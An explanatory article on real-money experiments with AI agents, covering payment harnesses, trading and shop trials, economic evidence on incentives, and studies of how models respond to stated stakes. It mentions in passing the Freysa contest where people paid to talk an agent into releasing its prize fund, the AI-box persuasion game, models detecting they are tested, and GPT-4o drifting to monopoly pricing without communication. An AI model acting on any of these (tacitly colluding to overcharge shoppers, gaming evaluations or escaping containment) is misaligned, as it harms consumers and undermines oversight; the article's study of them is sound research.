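# Real-stakes experiments on AI agents: what real money adds, what it confounds, and how to bound it

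## What is a real-stakes experiment with an AI agent?

A real-stakes experiment with an AI agent is a test in which someone gains or loses real money or goods as a result. *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart* describes a very small one at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven AI agents the details of a prepaid card holding $5 and told each to spend the money on anything it liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three chose to give the money to charity. The paper is a joke for SIGBOVIK, a spoof computer science conference, but the card was real and the donations went through.

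Other experiments have put agents in charge of a shop, a trading account or a prize fund. The usual argument for using real money is that tests with pretend money are too easy on agents, because nobody seriously tries to cheat them and their mistakes have no lasting effects. It is hard to tell whether real money fixes this, because it also changes who takes part, what the agent is told about its situation and how often researchers can afford to repeat the test.

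An agent, in this literature, is a language model that acts through tools, such as a wallet, a browser or email, over many steps. The harness is everything around the model that turns its output into actions: the prompt, the memory, the tools, the checks and the logs. Arena, which runs public leaderboards for AI models, similarly describes agents as "a model and a harness with many subcomponents and tools". The harness strongly affects what an agent can do. Two ChatGPT agents were able to fill in donation forms at KTH because their harness included a full web browser. Claude, working through a Chrome extension, cited a safety rule against typing card numbers and offered to fill in the rest of the form.

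The operator is the person or organisation that runs the experiment and sets its rules. A participant knowingly takes part, as a customer, an investor or an attacker. An adversarial participant is one who gains if the agent breaks its instructions. A bystander is affected by the experiment without having agreed to take part. Pressure is anything in the situation that pushes the agent away from its instructions or from good conduct, such as a customer pleading for a discount or a balance that keeps falling.

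### How software comes to control money

A language model only produces text. To move money, the harness needs access to an account and a tool that can draw on it, and a careful operator puts checks between the tool and the account. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) propose three layers. In the top layer, the model works out what to buy or pay, and it may answer the same prompt differently on different days. In the middle layer, fixed rules compare the proposed payment with the user's mandate, which states what the agent may do and how much it may spend. The settlement layer then executes only the payments that pass, without reinterpreting them. Davidovic and Tourpe offer this as a design principle and worry about adaptive systems that make irreversible payments without the middle layer. Many existing systems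 do not follow this design.

The account can take several forms. The Miami Herald reported that Meow, a financial technology company, opened its bank accounts to agents in April 2026. A payment card is easier to hand over, but the agent then has to use a checkout page designed for people. In one KTH trial, a cookie-consent banner covered the card fields, and the agent had to zoom out to find the dismiss button, which was partly off the screen.

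A crypto wallet needs neither a bank nor a checkout page. Wallet software derives an address from a private key, a long secret number, and whoever holds the key controls the money. FinTech Weekly (2026) says wallets suit agents because they require no identity check. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, launched wallets for agents in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI* describes the session caps that let users limit spending. A loss cap is a limit on the agent's losses enforced by something outside the model. KTH's card had a built-in loss cap because it held only $5.

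It is unclear how much ordinary use these payment routes get. Coinbase's wallets run on the x402 payment protocol, whose volume passed $600 million by early 2026, according to figures in the Miami Herald. A briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), reported that volumes had fallen materially by July and that incentives might have produced much of the early demand.

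Several well-known experiments run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A transaction on the Ethereum blockchain is an instruction that the sender signs with a private key. *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, explains that the instruction goes out to the network, a computer acting as validator executes it and includes it in a block, and the sender pays a fee. After a while the block becomes final, and changing it would take an attack costing many billions of dollars. No bank can reverse the payment if an agent pays the wrong person.

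A smart contract is a program on the blockchain with its own balance. *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine because it runs as programmed and its transactions can't be reversed. A contract can hold a prize fund, or it can give an agent some powers over money and withhold others. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading experiment, DX Terminal Pro, that used contracts in the second way. Its vaults let an agent swap one token for another but not withdraw the user's funds, and software outside the model rejected impossible trades before they reached the blockchain.

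### Whose money, whose hands, and what the agent knows

"Real stakes" runs together three questions that have separate answers.

One difference between these experiments is who can lose. At KTH, only the operator could. In Alpha Arena, a trading contest in October and November 2025, the operator also put up the money, with the company Nof1 giving six language models $10,000 each. The final balances reported by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, add up to about $42,300 of the original $60,000. But Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* stresses that the models faced real counterparties, and those traders were bystanders who had not been asked whether they wanted to be in a study. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the participants themselves could lose. Sixty-nine employees of the AI company let agents buy and sell their belongings, handed over the goods, and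 afterwards each received a $100 gift card, plus or minus the value of what they had traded.

Experiments also differ in who controls the funds. An agent with a card number can try to spend whatever the card holds. The agents in DX Terminal Pro could trade but not withdraw. One of the three KTH donors, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3, chose the Wikimedia Foundation and then asked the researchers to complete the checkout, so a human made the payment. An operator can truthfully describe all three cases as an agent spending real money, but they test rather different things.

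Experiments also differ in what the operator tells the agent. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Its instructions stated that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The model could not own anything, so people would have borne any real loss, although the instructions described the bankruptcy as the model's own. Parts of the setup were also simulated. Anthropic explains that the email tool sent no real email and that Andon Labs, the safety company that helped run the shop, played the wholesaler without the model's knowledge. For Alpha Arena, Nof1 showed the prompts that listed each model's cash and positions but not the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions, so outsiders could not tell from its announcement whether the models had been told that the money was real.

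An agent may not believe what it is told. All eleven KTH agents read that the card was a gift, but Minimax 2.5 concluded in its visible reasoning that the card was stolen and the offer was a scam. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had started in the folder containing their draft, guessed that it was in a study, though it thought the study was about social engineering. Both models refused, but neither refusal is good evidence of how a model treats money it believes it may spend.

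### Four ways real stakes could add pressure

Real money may make people try harder. A volunteer who tests an agent for an afternoon has little reason to come back the next day with a better idea, but someone who has paid for each attempt and can win a prize fund may have plenty. The agent then faces better arguments and better lies, even if it is never told that money is involved.

Things may also happen in a real-stakes experiment that nobody scripted. A simulation imitates money, customers or markets, and nobody gains or loses from it. Its designer has to write the customers and the obstacles, and will leave out whatever they didn't think of. Nobody at KTH would have thought to include the cookie banner. Nof1 makes the same point about markets, where imaginary trades cannot reproduce adverse selection. This is the tendency of better-informed traders to accept just those offers that will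 cost the other side money.

A third possibility is that the agent acts differently because it believes its actions have real consequences. Unlike the other two routes, this one depends on the model's beliefs. A convincing simulation could produce the belief with no money at risk, and an experiment with real money may fail to produce it if the model suspects a test. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not it says so, is called evaluation awareness.

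Finally, the operator cannot rerun a bad day. In a simulation, the operator can restore the balance, wipe the customers' memories and start again, or discard an embarrassing run. After a real loss, the agent has to trade the next morning with less money, perhaps against people who have noticed its weakness, and its mistakes can compound in ways that short tests don't allow. The drawback is that the operator has only one history and nothing to compare it with.

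### From a written vignette to a paying attacker

Experiments differ in how much of the situation is real. The least realistic kind is the vignette, in which the model reads about a situation and states a choice. For example, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu had GPT-4o play three kinds of two-player game from economics, across fifty sessions of eighteen scenarios, with payoffs that existed only as numbers in the text.

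A simulation adds an environment that responds to the agent's actions. In the simulation that preceded DX Terminal Pro, about 3,500 people took part, and 36,651 agents made 2.07 million trades in a play-money market. Barton and colleagues learned a lot from it about how agents herd, but they do not count it as evidence of reliable trading because the currency had no value outside the game.

Paper trading uses a live market instead of an invented one, but the money is still imaginary. Nof1 calls paper trading a useful baseline and could have run Alpha Arena this way, at the same exchange prices. But an imaginary order affects no one, because it cannot move the price and has no trader on the other side.

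The next kind of experiment uses real funds and friendly users, as in Project Vend, where the shop's customers were mostly the operator's own staff. The last kind uses real funds and paying attackers. The best-known example is Freysa, a 2024 contest in which people paid for each message they sent to an agent instructed never to release its prize fund.

An experiment can rank high on the scale in one respect and low in another. Alpha Arena had real money and hostile strangers but almost no users, and Project Vend sold real snacks but used simulated email.

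### The case for live arenas

*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) presents a live arena called Ante as a response to the limits of other tests. Fixed question sets leak into training data, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. Tests in which agents browse or write code are richer, but the agent completes one bounded task and stops, whereas deployed agents run continuously and spend money. The article argues that an agent may behave quite differently from one in a single test run if it has to pay to take part, cover its computing costs and compete with others.

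Ante is a continuously running contest in which outside developers connect their own agents, which use hints to make guesses and collect rewards. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 351 million decisions and 128,000 completed episodes. The operator periodically changes the wording and encoding of the hints, but not the rules of the game. If an agent's results collapse right after a change, the size of the drop gives an estimate of how much the agent had relied on memorised patterns. Results did drop sharply for some strong agents, but barely changed for those that seemed to ignore the hints. Overall results recovered within hours.

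The article acknowledges that it is less clear what recovered, because a developer may have rewritten the prompt overnight. It accepts this uncertainty in order to test the whole deployed system, including the people involved. It also lists ways rewards can spoil the evidence, including spam, collusion and excessive risk-taking, and recommends using live arenas in addition to ordinary benchmarks.

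Barton and colleagues take this argument further, holding that evaluations in finance have to measure real execution too. Strategies that do well in tests on historical prices have long tended to fail in real trading because of fees, thin markets and other traders reacting to the same signal.

### The case for laboratory tests

Chen and colleagues want evidence before the agent makes decisions that matter. They would have a model play controlled games, vary its role, its beliefs about the other player, the wording and the payoffs, and infer from its choices what it behaves as if it wants. Controlled games show what the model would have done under different payoffs, and researchers can compare its choices with decades of economists' results from people playing the same games.

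Chen and colleagues fitted GPT-4o's choices to a formula with a weight for guilt, meaning dislike of coming out ahead of the other player. The weight was 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. Roughly, the model acted as if every dollar of advantage cost it 67 cents. Its choices also hardly changed when the payoffs did. Chen and colleagues call such models "nice but naïve", a diagnosis that depends on having changed only the payoffs.

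They think a model's profile should also predict its behaviour outside the games that produced it, so they tested their models on safety benchmarks, moral dilemmas and a simulated market in which two agents repeatedly set prices. When GPT-4o was prompted not to undermine profits, its prices drifted to the monopoly level and sometimes above it, even though the two sellers did not communicate. Regulators would rather discover this in a simulation than after shoppers have been overcharged. The proposal is modelled on bank stress tests, in which a bank has to survive a bad scenario on paper.

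A developer might train a model to recognise the famous games and play them nicely. Chen and colleagues answer that the evaluator can draw on an enormous range of payoffs and framings that the developer has not seen. They add that playing fair whatever the payoffs is itself a sign of such training. They would treat deliberate test-detection the way emissions law treats software that cheats an exhaust test. Any certificate would cover one model version with its prompt, tools and field of use, and would lapse when any of them changed.

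## Do people behave differently when their own money is at risk?

Much of the pressure on an agent in a real-stakes experiment comes from people, such as customers who want a discount, investors who want a return, and attackers who want the prize fund. If these people would behave the same way for play money, the operator would not need to use real money. Economists have argued for decades about whether real money changes behavior, because their field pays its experimental subjects and psychology often does not. Their answer differs for how hard people try, what they choose on average, and how much their choices vary.

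### Why economists pay their subjects

The usual justification comes from the economist Vernon Smith, who argued in *Experimental economics* (1976) that the decisions of suitably motivated people in a laboratory can help test theories of the whole economy. To test a theory of markets, an experimenter has to know what the goods are worth to each buyer, which nobody can look up. Smith's solution, induced value theory, is to have people trade worthless tokens that the experimenter has promised to buy from each buyer afterwards at a known price.

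Suppose a buyer can buy tokens for $1.50 each, and the experimenter promises to pay the buyer $3 for the first, $2 for the second and $1 for the third. The buyer would earn $1.50 on the first token and 50 cents on the second but lose 50 cents on the third, so should stop at two. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, gives the general version. If the experimenter pays R(q) for q tokens and each costs p, the profit is R(q) − pq, which is largest where R′(q), the payment for one more token, equals p. This is the buyer's best choice however much they care about money, as long as they prefer more to less.

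Smith calls that proviso nonsatiation. By 1982 he had added two more conditions. Saliency requires the reward to depend on the person's choices in a way the person understands, which rules out a flat fee for turning up. Dominance requires the reward to outweigh everything else the person cares about, such as boredom, effort or what other people earn. A buyer who thinks 50 cents isn't worth the effort of haggling over the second token will stop at one, and the experimenter will misjudge the demand. Smith paid traders in some of his markets a 5-cent commission to make up for this effort.

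Smith accepted that people can also care about pretend profits, and thought that experiments in which subjects act as if profits were real could be informative. But he expected their results to vary more with the experimenter, the group and the difficulty of the task.

In this theory, money gives the experimenter control over motives. It isn't meant to make the laboratory lifelike, and Smith thought an experiment should be relevant to its purpose whether or not it resembled the world. An operator who gives an agent real money for realism is making a different argument, and may not gain that control. Project Vend's customers paid for their snacks, but someone who talks a shopkeeping model into an unreasonable discount may enjoy the joke more than the saving, in which case dominance fails even though the money is real.

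### Trying harder and doing better

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of pay for the same task. They did not choose the studies at random, and they ask readers to treat the review as an informed essay. The most common result was that pay did not change average performance. When it did, the change usually came from paying people a little instead of nothing. Multiplying a modest payment by two, four or twenty seldom had a similar effect.

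People put in more effort for more money. In one of the reviewed experiments, people memorised which noun went with which digit, for 1 cent or 5 cents each. Their pupils widened slightly more for the 5-cent items, a sign of mental effort, and they got 55% of those right, compared with 18% of the 1-cent items. But extra effort improves performance only on some tasks. In another study, people paid to remember a list of accounting controls worked about three minutes longer than unpaid subjects and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8, but were hardly better at recognising the items on a new list.

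Paying people sometimes made them perform worse. Experimenters gave subjects a simple formula for predicting which students had won honours and told them that it was right 70% of the time and hard to beat. Unpaid subjects mostly used it and got 66% right. Subjects who earned 10 cents per correct answer tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. In two studies of puzzles that need a sudden change of approach, paid subjects took longer to find the new approach.

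Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to expect much more from very large payments, but few researchers had been able to afford them. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues later tested such payments with 1,236 students in Nairobi (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023). Each student first worked on one kind of problem without pay, then on another kind for a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

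In one problem, 1% of women have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Students had to estimate the probability that a woman who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 7.8%, because false positives far outnumber true ones, but most people guess far too high. Students spent about 40% longer on the problems with $130 at stake than with $1.30. Their error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%, and they improved measurably on only one of six tasks, a short test of whether people check their first intuition. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and economics-trained students to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to rise by 25% between no pay and ordinary pay, and by another 25% between ordinary and very high pay.

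Practice can matter as much as money. Camerer and Hogarth cite an estimate, co-authored by Smith, that one earlier session of practice brought bids in auction experiments into line with theory about as well as multiplying the pay by ten did.

### What people choose on average

Many of the choices that matter in an agent experiment, such as how much risk to take with savings or whether to be generous, have no correct answer. For these choices, real money often does change what people choose on average. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people answering hypothetical questions present themselves as bolder and kinder than they are. In games where one person decides how to divide a sum with a stranger, that person usually keeps substantially more when the money is real.

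*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) presents the best-known test of attitudes to risk. People made ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize was the same in both lotteries, and rose in equal steps from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. Someone who cares only about average winnings takes the safe lottery four times and then switches, because in the fifth choice, at even odds, the risky lottery pays $1.98 on average and the safe one $1.80. The number of safe choices measures caution. The experimenters drew one of the ten choices at random and played it for money.

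The experimenters then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, depending on the group, first hypothetically and then for cash. At the original stakes, these groups had made between 5.0 and 5.3 safe choices on average.

| Size of prizes | People | Safe choices, imaginary money | Safe choices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

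People became much more cautious when the large prizes were real, but hardly changed their choices when the prizes were imaginary. In the version with the largest prizes, six of the 18 participants refused any chance of going home with only $9, and chose the risky lottery only when its $346.50 prize was certain.

Everyone in the first experiment faced the large real prizes after the small ones, so experience could have caused part of the change, as the economist Glenn Harrison and co-authors pointed out. Holt and Laury then ran a second experiment, reported in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects*, in which 168 students each faced only one version. The average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 at the small stakes to 6.7 at stakes twenty times as large when the money was real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when it was imaginary. The effect remained, which is a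 problem for anyone who wants to use play money to study investors.

Very large sums can also overcome people's dislike of unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer. But people often reject low offers, and early studies found that raising the stakes barely changed this. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, suspected that those studies had produced too few low offers to tell. They ran the game in eight villages in north-east India, with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and designed it to encourage low offers.

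Responders became less likely to reject an equally unfair split as the stakes rose. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog's summary of the study, reports that responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stakes, worth roughly a year's income, but more than a quarter at the next level down, worth about a month's income. Proposers also offered smaller shares as the sums grew, so the raw rejection rates probably understate the change.

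Higher stakes also reduce generosity but don't eliminate it. In *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, people promised a share of a lottery prize to charity before they knew whether they had won. They promised a smaller share of a €1,000 prize than of a €5 prize, but still about 20% of the larger one. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models in a cooperation game, describes the effects of stakes on people in such games as usually modest.

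Camerer and Hogarth's guess about very large payments looks right for reasoning problems but wrong for some choices. Money gave the students in Nairobi a reason to think for longer, but it didn't give them a method they lacked, whereas Holt and Laury's subjects already knew how to choose the safe lottery.

### What people say they would pay

The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both for the same products. On average, people said they would pay 21% more than they actually paid.

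Measuring the most a shopper would really pay takes care because shoppers have an incentive to understate it. In a common method, the shopper states a maximum price and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the stated maximum, the shopper must buy at the drawn price. The shopper gains nothing by lying because the stated maximum determines whether they buy, but not how much they pay.

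The bias was larger for expensive products. Schmidt and Bijmolt had expected this, because a budget limits people only when they really have to pay. Estimates for other goods and methods are far higher. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, found that stated values were about 3.2 times actual ones. Requiring real payment can also reduce the number of buyers. In one experiment that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of people said they would buy an item such as a juicer or a box of chocolates, but only 9% did.

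### How much choices vary

Camerer and Hogarth found that in many of the studies where pay had no effect on average performance, it still made people's choices less varied. In one, committees of five voted on a policy, and each member earned more the closer the result came to that member's favourite point. When the experimenters raised the rate from a few cents per unit of distance to between $1 and $3, the committees' average decision hardly changed, but their decisions clustered much more tightly around the one that theory predicted. In another experiment, higher stakes halved the spread of the values people placed on an item.

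A likely explanation is that money discourages careless answers and choices made for fun. But in a notoriously difficult bidding problem, real money didn't change average performance and made results more varied, perhaps because people who couldn't find the right answer worked hard at different wrong ones.

### Losing money and paying to enter

Almost all of this evidence concerns money that people might win. Holt and Laury assured their subjects that they could not lose what they earned in the high-stakes round. A villager who turned down a bad offer gave up a great deal of money but went home no poorer. But an attacker who pays to send an agent a message, or an investor whose agent makes a bad trade, loses money they already had.

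The difference may matter a good deal. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and will often gamble to avoid one. An attacker who has spent $200 on failed messages might therefore keep paying in the hope of winning it back, but might just as well give up. Experiments with prizes do little to show which is more likely. Andersen and colleagues varied whether people came to the ultimatum game with money already in hand and found at most a small effect, but that money too was a gift from the experimenters.

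A fee also changes who takes part. Suppose a message costs $10 and the prize is $3,000. Someone who wants only the money should pay if they think their chance of success is above one in 300. The fee keeps out people who rate their chances lower, but lets in both skilled people and those who only think they are skilled. Similarly, the highest bid in an auction tends to come from the person who most overestimated the prize. People who enjoy the game will pay as well, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that even unpaid volunteers are unusually motivated. A difference between paying attackers and volunteers may therefore reflect who chose to take part.

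Holt and Laury's experiments include a small example of people risking their own money. To enter the high-stakes round, subjects had to give up their winnings from the first round, at most $3.85, for a chance at prizes at least twenty times as large. Nobody refused in 2002. In the second experiment, one student refused because she felt she had already earned enough.

### The AI-box games

People have also staked money on their ability to resist persuasion by a human playing an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised the AI-box game to challenge the idea that people could safely keep a superintelligent system locked up and only talk to it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they exchange text messages for two hours. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats,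 and wins if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to release the AI.

Yudkowsky has reported five games in which he played the AI. He won the first two, in which the gatekeepers would have received $10 and $20 for holding out. People then offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. After checking that they could afford to lose, he played three more games, winning one and losing two. He then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing.

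Five games are too few to show that gatekeepers resist better when their own money is at risk. If the stakes made no difference, both of the AI player's losses would still fall among the three expensive games 30% of the time. The gatekeepers were also different people, and the one who lost an expensive game later wrote that he had intended not to care about the money. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded anyone.

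The money may even have made the game less realistic. Within the story, a gatekeeper who came to believe the imaginary AI was friendly would have had a good reason to let it out, but having several thousand dollars at stake gave them a reason to refuse whatever the AI said.

### What to expect from people who pay to deal with an agent

A paying attacker will probably spend longer on each attempt than a volunteer would. The extra time should help with laborious work, such as reading old transcripts and varying a message that nearly succeeded, but it should help less if the attack needs a new idea. Practice can improve performance as much as a large rise in pay, so an operator who lets attackers come back and study earlier attempts may get a harder test than one who doubles the prize.

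Customers who spend their own money should buy less and pay less than people in a simulation say they would. Investors should become more cautious as the sums grow. If so, the play-money market that preceded DX Terminal Pro would be a poor guide to how much risk its users would accept with real money.

Real money should also make customers and investors behave less erratically, so their average behaviour becomes easier to measure. Averages are much less informative about attackers, because one successful message can empty a prize fund and the result of a contest may therefore depend on its most inventive entrant. Studies of ordinary students and villagers provide little evidence of how money affects that person.

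## Does a language model respond to stakes, and must it believe they are real?

Smith could control his subjects' motives because they took their profits home and preferred more to less. A language model does not take home or spend what it earns. A trading agent that makes $1,000 on Monday is the same model on Tuesday, unless the harness has written the profit into its memory. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, conclude that experimenters cannot actually pay a model and can at best tell it to maximise hypothetical payoffs.

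Money can still influence a model indirectly, partly through training. Models learn mostly from text written by people, who tend to be more careful with large sums, so a model may imitate that care. A developer could also reward a model for making profits, which would change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the weights normally stay fixed during an experiment. Money can then affect the model only through the text it reads, such as an account balance or a promise of payment, and through people, who may send it different messages when their own money is at stake.

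Real money therefore has no direct effect on such an agent. If a real wallet and a fake one produce the same text, the model will respond to both in the same way, apart from the usual randomness in its output. Experiments still need to test whether descriptions of stakes change what a model does, and whether the model has to believe them for that to happen.

### Promising a model money

Economists measure how hard people work by giving them dull tasks, such as adding up numbers, counting the zeros in a table or copying a distorted string of characters. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model did each task twenty times under each of five prompts. One prompt promised $0.50 for every correct answer, and another stated that there was no pay. Two more repeated these conditions but told the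 model that it was a human participant. The fifth did not mention pay or human participants.

The models got 68.1% of the answers right without a promise of pay and 68.6% with one. When they played the role of a human participant, they scored 68.6% with or without the promise. For any one model on any one task, the promise rarely changed more than two answers in twenty, and it lowered scores about as often as it raised them. The models had room to improve, since they solved only 25% of the sudoku puzzles and counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time.

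Belotti and colleagues attribute this to models having no "effort margin". A person can decide to concentrate harder, but a query to a model sets off a fixed computation, so the model always runs at full effort. The data do not fully support this explanation. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and they can do so at varying length. The experimenters set the reasoning effort to high wherever a model allowed it, and they capped each answer, including the reasoning, at roughly 1,500 words. Those settings left little room for a model to respond to the offer by thinking for longer, which is how the students in Nairobi responded to $130.

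Wang and colleagues had found much the same in four older models, using choices with no correct answer. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two assets with different returns. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. The researchers scored how consistent the choices were. A model whose choices all fit a single set of preferences scores 1, and a score of 0.8 means, roughly, that the choices fit only if one allows for waste of up to a fifth of the budget. The standard prompt included a payment rule, under which one randomly chosen round would determine the payoff. Deleting this rule lowered GPT-4o's score on this task by 0.004 and otherwise made no clear difference.

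### Writing bigger numbers

Making the promised sums larger has more varied effects. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000, only one of the four models, the small Qwen2.5-7B, became less consistent. Its score fell from 0.980 to 0.802 at the largest stakes. It fell further, to 0.739, when the researchers kept the original stakes but put all 25 questions into one prompt. The drop at larger stakes may simply reflect difficulty working with large numbers.

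Han and colleagues tested how the size of penalties affects play in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds. If both cooperated, each received a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each received 6. A player who defected alone received 0 and left the other with 10. The researchers then multiplied all the penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this scaling doesn't change the best strategy.

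All five models changed their behaviour anyway. Grok 4.20 changed the most, cooperating in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the least, and its cooperation rate varied only between 37% and 45%. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the numbers grew, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less.

This does not show that the models responded to how much was at stake. The largest changes came when the penalties were smallest, at decimals such as 0.06, and the models showed no common pattern as penalties rose from their original values. Han and colleagues do not claim to know whether the size of the numbers or the way they were written made the difference. At the two smallest scales, all five models also cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative, which would be unlikely if they cared about their penalties.

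*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models on the high-stakes ultimatum game that Andersen and colleagues had run in Indian villages. The villagers offered smaller shares as the sums grew, but only one of the ten models did so steadily. The models also played the dictator game, in which the other player can't refuse the offer. A proposer who worries about rejection should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, but only five of the models did. The other five therefore missed the ultimatum game's basic incentive, whatever the stakes.

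### What a gamble is worth to a model

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on stated stakes. It measures how much models would give up to avoid risk. Suppose a model can choose between a fixed number of tokens, an imaginary currency, and a gamble that pays 20 tokens half the time and nothing otherwise. The experimenter varies the fixed amount from 5 to 15 tokens and asks each question many times. If the model gambles whenever the fixed amount is 7 or less and takes the fixed amount whenever it is 8 or more, it values the gamble about as much as a certain 7.5 tokens, which is called its certainty equivalent. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so this model would be giving up about a quarter of the average winnings for certainty.

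A model that only compared averages would gamble when the sure amount was 9 tokens, take the sure amount when it was 11, and have no preference at 10. If it takes the sure amount at 10, it switches between 9 and 10, so a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral on this scale. OpenAI's models have moved towards that figure, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the gamble's average payoff and pick whichever option is larger. That would also explain why rewording the question hardly affects most of them.

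The results changed when the researchers used dollars and raised the amounts. The gamble now paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the average rose from $10 to $10 million. To avoid the gamble, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. Giving up 15% at the highest stakes means accepting about $8.5 million for certain instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from nothing to about 8%. Two older or smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

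People in Holt and Laury's experiments also became more cautious as the prizes grew, but only when the money was real. The newer models did so with imaginary money, though over a far wider range of amounts. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two explanations: the models may be copying human caution from their training text, or later safety training may have taught them to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences. Neither explanation requires the model to believe anyone will be paid. The result matters for real accounts because a trial with a small sum may not show how the same agent will handle a large one.

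The researchers also varied who would receive the tokens. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. Claude Opus 5's was 9.10 for itself, 7.98 for a person and 9.48 for another AI. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no meaningful difference.

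Finally, the researchers told the models what the tokens would lead to. An AI recipient would get extra processors, or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful and aligned behaviour. A human recipient would get $10 per token. By the researchers' count, eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these consequences, and 18 of the 20 reliable shifts were towards caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious when a person stood to gain money, but not when the consequences were for an AI. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious only when they were for an AI, although it was already very cautious on people's behalf. GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the consequences.

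These shifts do not show that the models wanted processors or expected to get them. Mikaelson and colleagues say it is unclear what it would mean for a model to treat a task as real, and they take no position on whether any model did. Mentioning a consequence may just prompt more cautious language. Something similar happened when the text mentioned people who could be affected. Claude Opus 5 had to choose between a safe and a risky fund for teachers' pensions. It calculated that the risky fund had the higher average return but chose the safe one, saying that the teachers had not agreed to the risk and would bear the losses. The researchers also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

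### Offering a model real money

Very few researchers have made models an offer they intended to honour. Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues at KTH did, with their $5 card, but the models' answers hardly read like responses to an incentive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it could not own things and had no use for purchases. Codex with GPT-5.1 treated the gift as a leak of card details and advised the researchers to freeze the card.

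When an agent did spend the money, its choice of charity seemed to depend on what it had read. One ChatGPT agent could read the account's memory of its owner, a security researcher, and gave the $5 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation because digital rights suited his field. The same agent without the memory chose Médecins Sans Frontières. Cesarano and colleagues ran each condition once and never offered an agent a pretend card, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered that the money was real.

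Another offer, in May 2025, came closer to a direct comparison. Researchers offered several models a share of $100 for reporting their own misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that conflict with what their developers intended. Each model could say how it wanted its share spent. The researchers asked each model five times, and most said they were not misaligned. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported itself all five times and Gemini 2.0 Flash once, for fairly minor faults such as inventing facts and producing biased text.

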